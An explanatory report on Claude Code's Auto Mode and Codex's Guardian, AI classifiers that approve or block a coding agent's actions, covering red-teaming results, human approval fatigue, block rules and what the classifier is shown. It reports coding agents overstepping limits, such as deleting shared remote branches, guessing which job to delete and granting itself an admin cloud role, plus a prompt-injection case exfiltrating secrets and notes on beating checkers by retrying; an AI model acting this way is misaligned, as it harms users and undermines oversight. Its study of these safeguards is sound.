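# Claude Code's Auto Mode and Codex's Guardian: how AI checkers approve a coding agent's actions, and how well they do it

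## What are Auto Mode and Guardian, and what happened in October 2026?

In October 2026, *Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, tested Auto Mode and Guardian, the two most widely used AI checkers for coding agents, against an adversarial AI agent. In an experimental setting, the checkers failed to block more than half of the agent's attacks. The researchers used the results to help improve checkers of this kind. The rest of this report covers the two products and how well they work, and does not describe the attack methods.

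Auto Mode is a feature of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and Guardian is a similar feature of OpenAI's Codex. In both tools, an AI model works on someone's computer and sometimes proposes a step that could do damage. A person used to have to approve such steps one by one. With Auto Mode or Guardian switched on, a second AI model approves or blocks them instead.

### A request to tidy up

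A coding agent is an AI model that does software work by itself. It runs commands, edits files, looks at the results and picks the next step, sometimes for hours, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. The agent generally has the same access as whoever started it, so its mistakes can affect real files and servers.

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Most programmers keep their code in git, a system that records every version of a project. A branch is a separate line of work within the project. A programmer might make one to try out a new login page, then merge it into the main version if the page works. Finished and abandoned branches pile up, some only on the programmer's own machine (local branches) and others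 on a server the whole team shares (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, worked out a pattern to select the ones it wanted by name, and issued a command to delete them.

Listing the branches and deleting them were separate actions. An action, or tool call, is a single step that the agent proposes, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), a file edit or a web request. The listing was harmless, but the deletion could have wiped out a colleague's unfinished work, and the user may have meant only local branches. Anthropic attributes incidents like this to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

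The traditional safeguard is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before it runs. In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user with the old branches would have seen the delete command and been able to refuse it. A careful reader would have noticed that the command reached the team's server, but someone on their fortieth prompt of the afternoon might well have clicked "yes". This approval fatigue is a large part of why both companies added a second model.

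A sandbox is a different kind of protection, a technical boundary that limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex's default settings, which let the agent read files, edit those under a folder fixed in advance and run local commands, all without network access. Deleting a branch on a shared server means contacting that server, so the agent would have to request permission to run the command outside the sandbox.

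However, the sandbox's boundary ignores a command's purpose, so it blocks a harmless web look-up as well as the deletion. It also doesn't stop an agent from ruining a file inside the permitted folder. Anthropic adds that sandboxes need upkeep because each new capability must be configured, and that anything requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can be used together with prompts, which determine whether an action runs, to limit what that action can touch.

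A checker is an AI model, separate from the agent, that takes the person's place at the prompt. It receives the proposed action along with what the user has asked for, and either approves or blocks the action. Anthropic says Auto Mode would block the deletion in the branch case because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent is then told about the block and has to find a safer approach or go back to the user. If the user had listed the remote branches by name and asked for their deletion, the same command would probably have been fine. A sandbox cannot distinguish the two cases, because it acts on the command, which is identical in both.

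Trębacz and colleagues concede that OpenAI's checker gives up the determinism of traditional security systems in exchange for expressivity. It can take the user's intentions into account, but it isn't guaranteed to judge them correctly every time.

So far, the agent has only been too eager. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in content it reads, such as a file, a web page or the output of another program. Suppose a file in one of the old branches tells the reader to post the project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords, to some web address "for validation". The agent receives both the user's request and the file's contents as text, so it may follow the outsider's instruction even though the user never wrote it. In one respect, this case is easier for a checker than the deletion, because nothing in a request to tidy up branches could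 justify sending passwords to an unknown address.

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Testers create dangerous situations themselves and repeatedly try to get them past the checker, rather than waiting for an agent to misread a request about branches. Both companies red-team their own checkers. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and AI models both took part at OpenAI, and that they found cases in which the checker could be misled into approving commands. Failure rates from red-teaming measure how well a checker holds up against someone trying to beat it, and the agent that misread the request about branches wasn't trying to do that. More than half of the attacks got through in October, but this does not mean that more than half of all dangerous actions get through in ordinary use.

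The study's lead researchers, Alex Remedios and Simon Storf, worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024 as a pilot to speed up AI safety research and foster new talent. The other two researchers, Fabien Roger and John Hughes, are at Anthropic, and Hughes also wrote the engineering post with the branch example. The study is therefore more like a developer attacking its own product and a competitor's, and publishing an unflattering figure, than an outside audit of Auto Mode.

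### Guardian is Auto-review

OpenAI's checker has three names: Auto-review, Guardian and "Approve for me". OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, defines Auto-review as a separate reviewer agent that replaces manual approval at the sandbox boundary. In the program code, it is called Guardian. The reviewer's policy is in a folder called `guardian`, and a company can replace part of it through a setting called `guardian_policy_config`. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, posting on X as gdb (2026), used both names when the feature came out, writing that Auto-review was live, "using a guardian agent". In the ChatGPT desktop app, the mode appears as "Approve for me" in the menu and as Auto-review on the settings page, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide to permissions.

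Auto Mode is one of Claude Code's six permission modes, which range from Manual mode to one that skips nearly all checks. In Auto Mode, a checker replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic calls the checker itself "the classifier".

The two checkers review different actions. Guardian reviews requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly those to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI calls this a reviewer swap rather than a grant of permission, because the agent's limits stay the same. Actions the sandbox already permits run without review. Auto Mode's classifier reviews most shell commands and network requests whether or not there is a sandbox, but it doesn't review ordinary edits inside the project folder. Either checker would normally review the deletion of the remote branches, Guardian because the action leaves the sandbox and Auto Mode because it is a shell command that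 no harmless category covers.

### From preview to default

At the start of 2026, a Claude Code user who was tired of permission prompts could set up a sandbox or turn the prompts off with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented the new setting on March 24 as a middle path between approving every action by hand and checking nothing. It began as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Enterprise customers and users of the API, which lets other software call Claude, were due to follow within days. Anthropic published the engineering post on March 25. Its opening sentence, that Claude Code asks for approval by default, is no longer true.

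OpenAI released Auto-review about a month later. Brockman posted about it on April 24, and Trębacz and colleagues, writing on April 30, said it had come out the previous week. Their argument for it closely resembles Anthropic's. Codex users had been choosing between a default mode with frequent prompts and a Full Access mode with no sandbox, and many found the default mode too tiresome. By the end of April, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by text processed.

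Auto Mode meanwhile reached Pro, a plan for individual subscribers, in the week of May 18 (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). In the first week of June, Anthropic extended it to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers had to opt in (Anthropic, 2026). It became generally available to all Claude Code users on July 10.

Until then, people had to choose Auto Mode to get it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), dated August 7, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in Auto Mode from August 14. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch for the news site 9to5Mac on the day it happened. Users who had already set a different default could keep it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to change. Enterprise customers, and those who reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still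 had to opt in for the time being so that their administrators could review the change.

On October 22, the date of the red-teaming study, Anthropic added a notice to the August announcement. Anthropic said that in the following week Auto Mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, not just Claude Code, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the same change in their organizations.

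According to the latest documentation, Claude Code starts in Auto Mode by default from version 2.1.283 on. This applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and with every provider. The developer and blogger Ganglani (2026) noted in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that version 2.1.330 came out on November 20, so anyone who keeps the program up to date has a later version than 2.1.283.

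Sessions still start in Manual mode for organizations whose accounts are configured for HIPAA, the American law on health data. In recent versions, so do scripted runs that don't specify a mode. Some older models don't support Auto Mode. Administrators can turn it off for all their users, and Anthropic can suspend it remotely.

Claude Code now uses its checker by default, but Codex users have to choose theirs. OpenAI's guide to permissions suggests that users start with the mode that asks them for approval, and in the desktop app they have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. Error rates matter more when a checker is on by default, because many of the people relying on it may never have thought about whether they wanted it.

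Ganglani and Anthropic disagree about whether the new default makes those people safer. Ganglani tells teams that they "quietly loosened" their safety posture by updating. Anthropic says Auto Mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. They seem to have different users in mind. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that the switch is arguably a step back for someone who approves every action carefully. Someone who clicks through the prompts has much less to lose, and it is possible to measure how many developers do that.

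## Why let a second model approve what the first one does?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. Anthropic sees these high rates as a sign of approval fatigue. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised only that the March figure wasn't higher.

But a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so someone who read every command closely would still approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's checker, which can't get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

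The way people treat plans is a better clue. Claude Code can write out what it intends to do and ask the user to approve the whole plan before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, against 3% of individual prompts, so they are willing to say no. But people turn down plans for many reasons besides danger (they may just want the feature built differently), and a plan is much easier to read than a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of even a short command, `python3 setup.py`, where the user who approves it is agreeing to run whatever is inside that script. The paper analyzed 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that uninformative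 prompts played a part in 31 of them.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the two companies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

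A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. But 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, this loss of care matters less, because they still check the most important prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that people drifted towards approval when reviewing pull requests, a slower kind of review. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project, which someone normally reads before merging it. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. They approved 27.9% of the requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests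 written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, mainly because of the drop in comments. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because they had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents' code improved, both more approvals and fewer comments would have been justified.

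### Ways around the prompt

Many Claude Code users avoid prompts by writing allow-rules, which let any command that matches a pattern run without approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

A rule that permits a code formatter does little harm, but most of these rules were much broader. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. These seem to be shares of all users, which would mean that hardly anyone who wrote a rule wrote only narrow ones. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files, so a rule that allows every `python` command allows almost anything.

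Other users turn the checks off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Even people who worry about security do this. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the dangers of prompt injection, interviewed two members of the Claude Code team in July 2026 and told them he still mostly ran the program with its checks off. He felt "incredibly guilty about it" and had begun switching to Auto Mode a few weeks earlier.

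Trębacz and colleagues describe three similar habits among Codex users. Some switch to Full Access mode. Others write rules that are too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its restrictions off. Other users keep the prompts but approve commands they don't fully understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise.

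Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative batch of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 720 went beyond the sandbox. In manual mode, each of the 720 would have stopped the agent until somebody answered, even if the action was only to fetch a harmless web page.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports of mishaps, and in 80 of them the user had worked around approval prompts by setting the agent to run without asking. These reports show that the realistic alternative to an AI checker is often no review at all. They can't show how often users who skip review come to harm, since nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong.

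Trębacz and colleagues argue that a coding agent told to judge its own actions would be under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, because developers optimize it to complete the user's task. A separate checker only has to decide whether an action should run, and its developers can test and improve that decision without changing the agent.

### One dangerous command

The strongest evidence that people miss dangerous prompts comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned before it made Auto Mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment with Claude Code's usual permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior.

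Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also had Auto Mode judge the same commands, so each session has two verdicts, one from the tester and one from Auto Mode.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and Auto Mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that Auto Mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that Auto Mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

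| | Auto Mode blocked | Auto Mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and Auto Mode, together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than Auto Mode blocked alone.

The testers also did worse on the commands that Auto Mode missed. They caught only 5.2% of those (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands that it blocked (137 of 937). Perhaps the commands that got past the checker looked more innocent to everyone. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but the testers tended to miss the same commands as Auto Mode.

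Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while Auto Mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain less of this drop than it seems to, because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

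Even 17% is very low. If every tester had stayed as alert as the early ones, they would have caught about 180 commands instead of 143, still far short of 937. Fatigue therefore doesn't explain most of the failure, which suggests that people weren't reading the prompts, couldn't interpret them or didn't much care what happened in a test environment.

That last possibility is the main weakness of the experiment. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and an employee whose command might wipe the company's database has much more reason to read it. People also tend to take more care when they know someone is watching, which would push the result the other way, but this probably doesn't fully make up for having nothing at stake. It's also unclear how many of the testers write software for a living. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its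 chart, which Willison reproduced on his blog.

Anthropic describes the planted commands behind the 89% as "clearly dangerous", but an agent's real mistakes, like deleting the old branches, are often less clear. The experiment also didn't count harmless actions that Auto Mode would have blocked, so a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result is therefore meaningful only alongside a low false-positive rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

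### When people do read the prompt

People were much more alert in a smaller independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling. The 34 participants who approved every action by hand blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

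However, Yan's prompts were much easier to review. They described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were overreach. Someone who sees a doubtful request every two or three prompts has good reason to keep reading, whereas Anthropic's testers might see fifty routine commands before one that mattered. The two results are compatible if people pay less attention when prompts are hard to read and rarely matter, as is the case with a coding agent's prompts.

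Yan also tested a setup in which a model approved some actions and referred the rest to a person, with another 44 participants. The model referred all 7 overreach actions and 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. The participants then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked those actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped all of the overreach, but also the 3 necessary actions.

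Not all of these approvals were lapses. The overreach action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 84% of this group allowed and many people would be glad of. (More worryingly, 36% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.) A person at the prompt can agree to something they never asked for, but a checker can only infer what that person would have wanted.

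Practitioners also supervise agents for reasons other than safety. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works. Someone who reads the prompts may notice that the agent is building the wrong feature. Anthropic's experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it did not measure this benefit.

### What happened in real sessions

For its other comparison, Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

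One scale measured the severity of the harm. A 0 was a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, like overwriting a scratch file. A 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database that real customers depend on, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A user may have good reasons to delete those rows, and an agent that does so on request hasn't overstepped.

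Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for Auto Mode. Anthropic says Auto Mode's rate was lower at every severity level it tested.

These were real projects with real consequences, which answers the main objection to the experiment. But the sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. In May and June, users still had to choose Auto Mode, and those who did may have been more experienced or may have kept it away from their most delicate work. Auto Mode could also look worse than it is, because people who let an agent work alone for hours give it more chances to do damage in a single session. "Manual approval" presumably also includes many users with broad allow-rules, whose riskiest commands never produced a prompt. For them, the 6.3% reflects those rules as much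 as the quality of human judgment.

Another problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of Auto Mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all Auto Mode sessions, so Auto Mode would have the higher rate. There is no particular reason to think the flagging rates differed that much, but Anthropic hasn't published them. It also hasn't published the number of sessions, so nobody else can calculate a margin of error.

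The grading could also favor Auto Mode. When Auto Mode's checker lets a harmful action through, it has often wrongly judged that the user consented. A grading model that reads the same conversation may make the same mistake and record the action as requested, so the harm isn't counted. People could grade a sample of the sessions to measure how often this happens, but Anthropic reports no such check.

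Anthropic also sells the product, and it designed both comparisons, chose what to publish and released the results in the announcement of the new default. The results still count as evidence, and an advantage of 937 to 143 could shrink a great deal without disappearing. The independent studies support the general claim that people skim, get used to approving and sometimes approve things they shouldn't. None of them tested Auto Mode against people working on their own code, so they support the direction of Anthropic's result much more strongly than its size.

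### Better than a tired person, but no guarantee

Some critics object to the whole approach. On the day Auto Mode came out, Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox, which refuses a forbidden connection every time. Trębacz and colleagues concede that OpenAI's checker is also non-deterministic.

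By August, he had read the results of the experiment and agreed that Auto Mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day. He also pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and was looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

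Anthropic argues that Auto Mode should be compared with the people who would otherwise approve each action. Cat Wu, one of the two team members in the July interview with Willison, conceded that Auto Mode doesn't catch everything, but said that for the main categories of risk, including prompt injection and data theft, the dangers were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

This is a convincing defense of the new default. A tired person isn't deterministic either, and seems to miss far more than the checker does. The case is even stronger for the quarter of sessions that started with no checks at all. Mowshowitz also sees Auto Mode as a tool for people who would otherwise be less careful.

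It is less convincing as an answer to Willison, who was comparing the checker with a sandbox, not a tired person. An average catch rate is also less reassuring against an attacker. A checker like the one in the experiment has roughly an eight-in-nine chance of stopping a dangerous command that an agent attempts by accident, but an attacker can try different commands until the checker allows one.

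## How does Auto Mode decide whether an action may run?

Claude Code first applies fixed rules and the user's settings, which decide whether many actions may run. Auto Mode's classifier, a second model, reviews the remaining actions. It compares each one with a list of dangerous kinds of action and with what the user asked for.

Anthropic described this procedure in its March engineering post and has revised it many times since. The plan is still recognizable, but the list of blocked actions is much longer, and some actions now get the opposite decision.

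### The rules that come first

According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 24, 2026, every action goes through the same steps in the same order, and the first step that applies determines whether the action may run.

Claude Code first checks the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks any action that matches it, in every permission mode. An ask rule brings up a permission prompt, even in Auto Mode. For example, a team that wants a person to look at each new pull request can write an ask rule for the command that creates pull requests. An allow rule lets a matching action run.

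When a session enters Auto Mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as `Bash(*)` for all shell commands or `Bash(python*)` for all Python programs, and restores them when the session leaves the mode. Anthropic explained in March that the commands most able to cause damage would otherwise bypass the classifier. Many users had written such rules, so Auto Mode would have changed little for them if the rules had stayed in force.

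Narrow rules, like `Bash(npm test)` for running a project's tests, remain active. Since June, users have been able to suspend those too with a setting called `classifyAllShell`. It sends shell commands to the classifier even when an allow rule permits them, according to *Claude Code v2.1.192 to v2.1.193 Major Updates* (2026) by Classmethod, a Japanese IT company. The drawback is that commands that would otherwise start at once have to wait.

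If no rule applies, Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the agent's working folder. Anthropic argued in March that the agent needn't wait for a verdict on each edit, because programmers can review these edits later through version control. Some paths are protected, such as `.git`, which contains the project's history, and `.claude`, which contains the agent's settings. Claude Code sends changes to these paths to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. It also asks the user the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the working folder.

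In September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier still reviewed commands that would delete a "critical path", such as the user's whole home folder. By late November, Claude Code asked the user to decide on these commands instead. In a terminal, Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

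### A quick answer, then a careful one

In the March design, the classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model reads the conversation and the proposed action, then writes a single token (the smallest unit of text a model writes), either yes to block or no to allow. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same input again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason through the case before it decides. The action also runs if the model allows it at this second stage.

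Using two stages saves time and money because the second is rarely needed. A model that reasons has to write many tokens, and a single careful stage would do that for every action. In Anthropic's March test, the quick stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. If a quick answer cost 1 unit and a reasoned one 10 (both prices are made up), a single careful stage would cost 10,000 units for 1,000 harmless actions. Two stages would cost 1,000 units for the quick answers and 850 for the 85 flagged actions, or 1,850 in all.

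The second look also takes less compute, because only the final instruction differs and the server can reuse nearly all its work from reading the input the first time.

A quick stage on its own would use even less compute, but it would interrupt the agent far too often. The reasoned stage removes most of those false alarms. It reviews only the actions the quick stage flags, so it can't block anything the quick stage let through. That is why Anthropic made the quick stage so cautious.

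It isn't clear how much of this design is still in use. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Sonnet 5 by September. According to the September version of Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier in most sessions "scores each action on an internal severity scale" instead of writing an explanation. Anthropic didn't explain how the score relates to the two stages, and had removed that sentence by October. But the documentation still links to the March post for more on how the parts of Auto Mode work together.

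Claude Code used to send the classifier a separate request for each action. According to the November documentation, Anthropic's server checks actions in many sessions as part of the agent's own model requests, and Claude Code sends separate requests only when the server can't do this.

### What counts as permission

An action can serve the user's goal even if the user hasn't authorized it. Under Anthropic's principle in March, what the user requests is authorized, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Even "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

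The command to delete the old branches goes to the classifier, which checks whether a block rule matches, then whether an exception applies, and then what the user wanted. The built-in "Git Destructive" rule explicitly covers deleting remote branches, and none of the standard exceptions applies.

That leaves the user's words, "clean up old branches", which don't name any branch. The agent chose the targets itself, so the classifier blocks the command. Under the September wording of the rule, the user must name both the destructive operation and its target, as in "Delete the remote branches `login-test` and `old-footer`".

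Anthropic's other example takes place on a cluster, a group of computers shared by many people. A user told the agent "cancel my job", meaning a program running there. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorized a cancellation, but Auto Mode blocks the deletion because the agent guessed which job to cancel, and it could have been a colleague's. The agent can resolve this by asking the user which job they mean.

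The classifier later made an exception for an easier version of this case. By September, it allowed an agent to delete the exact jobs that agent had created earlier in the same session, since nobody else could own them.

In August, Anthropic described an incident of its own in which the agent went beyond the request in another way. A user had asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier detected the mismatch.

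Users can approve a blocked action by telling the agent to go ahead, but they have to be specific. For example, "force-push this branch" lets the agent overwrite that branch's history on the server, but "you can force-push" doesn't, because the user hasn't said which branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it also covers later ones.

The classifier interprets prohibitions more broadly than permissions. If the user asks the agent not to deploy until they have reviewed the code, the classifier blocks any deployment, even one that the standard rules would permit. The agent can't lift the restriction by concluding that the review has happened. Reading permissions more narrowly seems right, since an overly broad reading can destroy a colleague's work, which is worse than the short delay caused by reading a prohibition too broadly.

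However, Claude Code doesn't save these statements as rules. The classifier looks for them in the conversation each time it checks an action, so a prohibition may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any boundary that has to hold.

The first agent can start extra agents, called subagents, to do part of the work. A subagent's instructions come from the first agent but appear in its conversation where a user's message would normally be, so everything the subagent does could look as if the user had authorized it. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the first agent hands it over, each action while the subagent works, and all of its work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still gets the results, with a security warning attached. The March post described the review at the handover,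 but according to the September documentation, versions before 2.1.178 didn't check the task description.

### What the classifier blocks

In March, Auto Mode came with more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorted into four groups. The November documentation lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action and no longer groups them, though the newer ones fit the old groups fairly well:

| Group | Examples from March 2026 | Examples from November 2026 |
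|---|---|---|
| **Destroying or leaking data** | Force pushes, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Discarding uncommitted work, tearing down cloud infrastructure |
| **Weakening security** | Disabling logs, adding login keys, changing the agent's own permissions | Removing a test that guards access control, exposing a local service to the internet |
| **Crossing trust boundaries** | Running code from outside projects, searching for usable passwords | Bypassing a company's internal source of software packages, pushing to a stranger's repository |
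| **Bypassing review or affecting other people** | Releasing to live systems, changing jobs the agent didn't create | Merging a pull request that no human has approved, switching a live feature on or off |

Much of this is ordinary work for a programmer, such as releasing software or switching features on. The rules cover steps that Anthropic wants the user to have asked for, and most of them don't block a step the user has requested. Anthropic added some of the later rules, on where different kinds of data may go, after tests by an outside company.

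Anthropic's March rules blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. Since version 2.1.211, the classifier has allowed pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, except branches with names like `production`, where a push may publish the software. It judges those pushes case by case. It still checks what each push contains, so it would block one with a password in the code. Teams that want to keep agents off the main branch can protect it on the server, which works whatever the classifier decides.

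The block rules also differ in strength. By August, Anthropic had introduced "hard denies", which no user request can override. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave Auto Mode or run the command themselves. The other block rules are "soft denies". An exception can override them, as can a user message that describes the exact action.

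In March, the few exceptions covered installing packages that the project already lists, logging in to services in the usual ways, and pushing to the branch the session was working on. The November list adds web requests that only read, and writing security-related code when the task calls for it. It also allows the agent to read the `.env` file and send a password from it to the service the password belongs to. Posting the same file to an unknown address, as in the earlier prompt injection example, would be exfiltration, so a rule based only on which file is used could not distinguish the two cases.

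### The trusted environment

Many of these rules depend on what counts as inside the organization. By default, that is only the working folder and the remote servers the project was already using when the session started. Everything else is external, including the company's other repositories and cloud storage.

This cautious default means the classifier initially blocks some routine work. Anthropic says in the October version of its configuration guide that organizations can prevent the most common false alarms by listing their main internal services and where they keep their code.

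They do this in plain English in a settings file. Anthropic suggests describing the infrastructure as one would to a new engineer. The file has four lists, `environment`, `allow`, `soft_deny` and `hard_deny`, and an organization can add to any of them. In Anthropic's sample file, the `environment` list names the company's code server. An exception in the `allow` list lets the agent release software to a test system, because that system is isolated and resets every night. A soft deny forbids changing a database's structure except through the official tool, and a hard deny forbids sending the project's contents to outside code-review services.

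The `environment` list can also name what needs extra protection, such as the databases that hold personal data. Until someone fills this in, the classifier relies on broad guesses, such as treating any server with `prod` in its name as a live system.

An organization's list replaces the built-in one unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. Someone who tries to tighten the policy by adding a single soft deny, but forgets this entry, removes the standard rules against force pushes and releases to live systems. Anthropic warns about this prominently, and the settings screen inserts the entry automatically when a user adds a first rule there. On October 31, Anthropic also changed Auto Mode so that an `allow` list without the entry no longer removes the built-in rule on the prompts of scheduled tasks. The other built-in rules can still be removed by leaving out the entry.

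Individual developers can edit their own lists, and administrators can distribute entries to everyone through managed settings. Claude Code combines both sets of entries. Developers can't remove their organization's entries, but they can add exceptions that override its soft denies. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to use an ordinary deny rule for anything that must never happen. Such a rule acts before the classifier, and nobody can override it.

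Claude Code ignores Auto Mode lists in the project's own folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions. Anthropic recommends putting a project's conventions in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions that both the agent and the classifier read. A line such as "never force push" then affects both what the agent tries and what the classifier allows.

The `/auto-mode-setup` command drafts these entries from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions. Claude Code offers to run it after blocking several actions in an environment that no one has described.

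### What the classifier doesn't receive

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, such as the contents of a file it has read.

Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent trying to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, or that the target was definitely its own. Even if the claim were an honest mistake, it could sway the classifier. Without the explanations, the classifier has to find the approval in the user's own words.

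Anthropic withholds the tool results for a different reason: they are where an outsider's instructions would appear, and those instructions could mislead the classifier if it read them. Anthropic also says the classifier can usually judge a command without the results.

Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the classifier also received the explanations and results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record gave the agent's framing more influence. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for either comparison, and the set contained only 52 actions, so the differences could be quite uncertain. The second result is unsurprising, though, because the classifier can't tell what the user authorized without seeing the user's messages.

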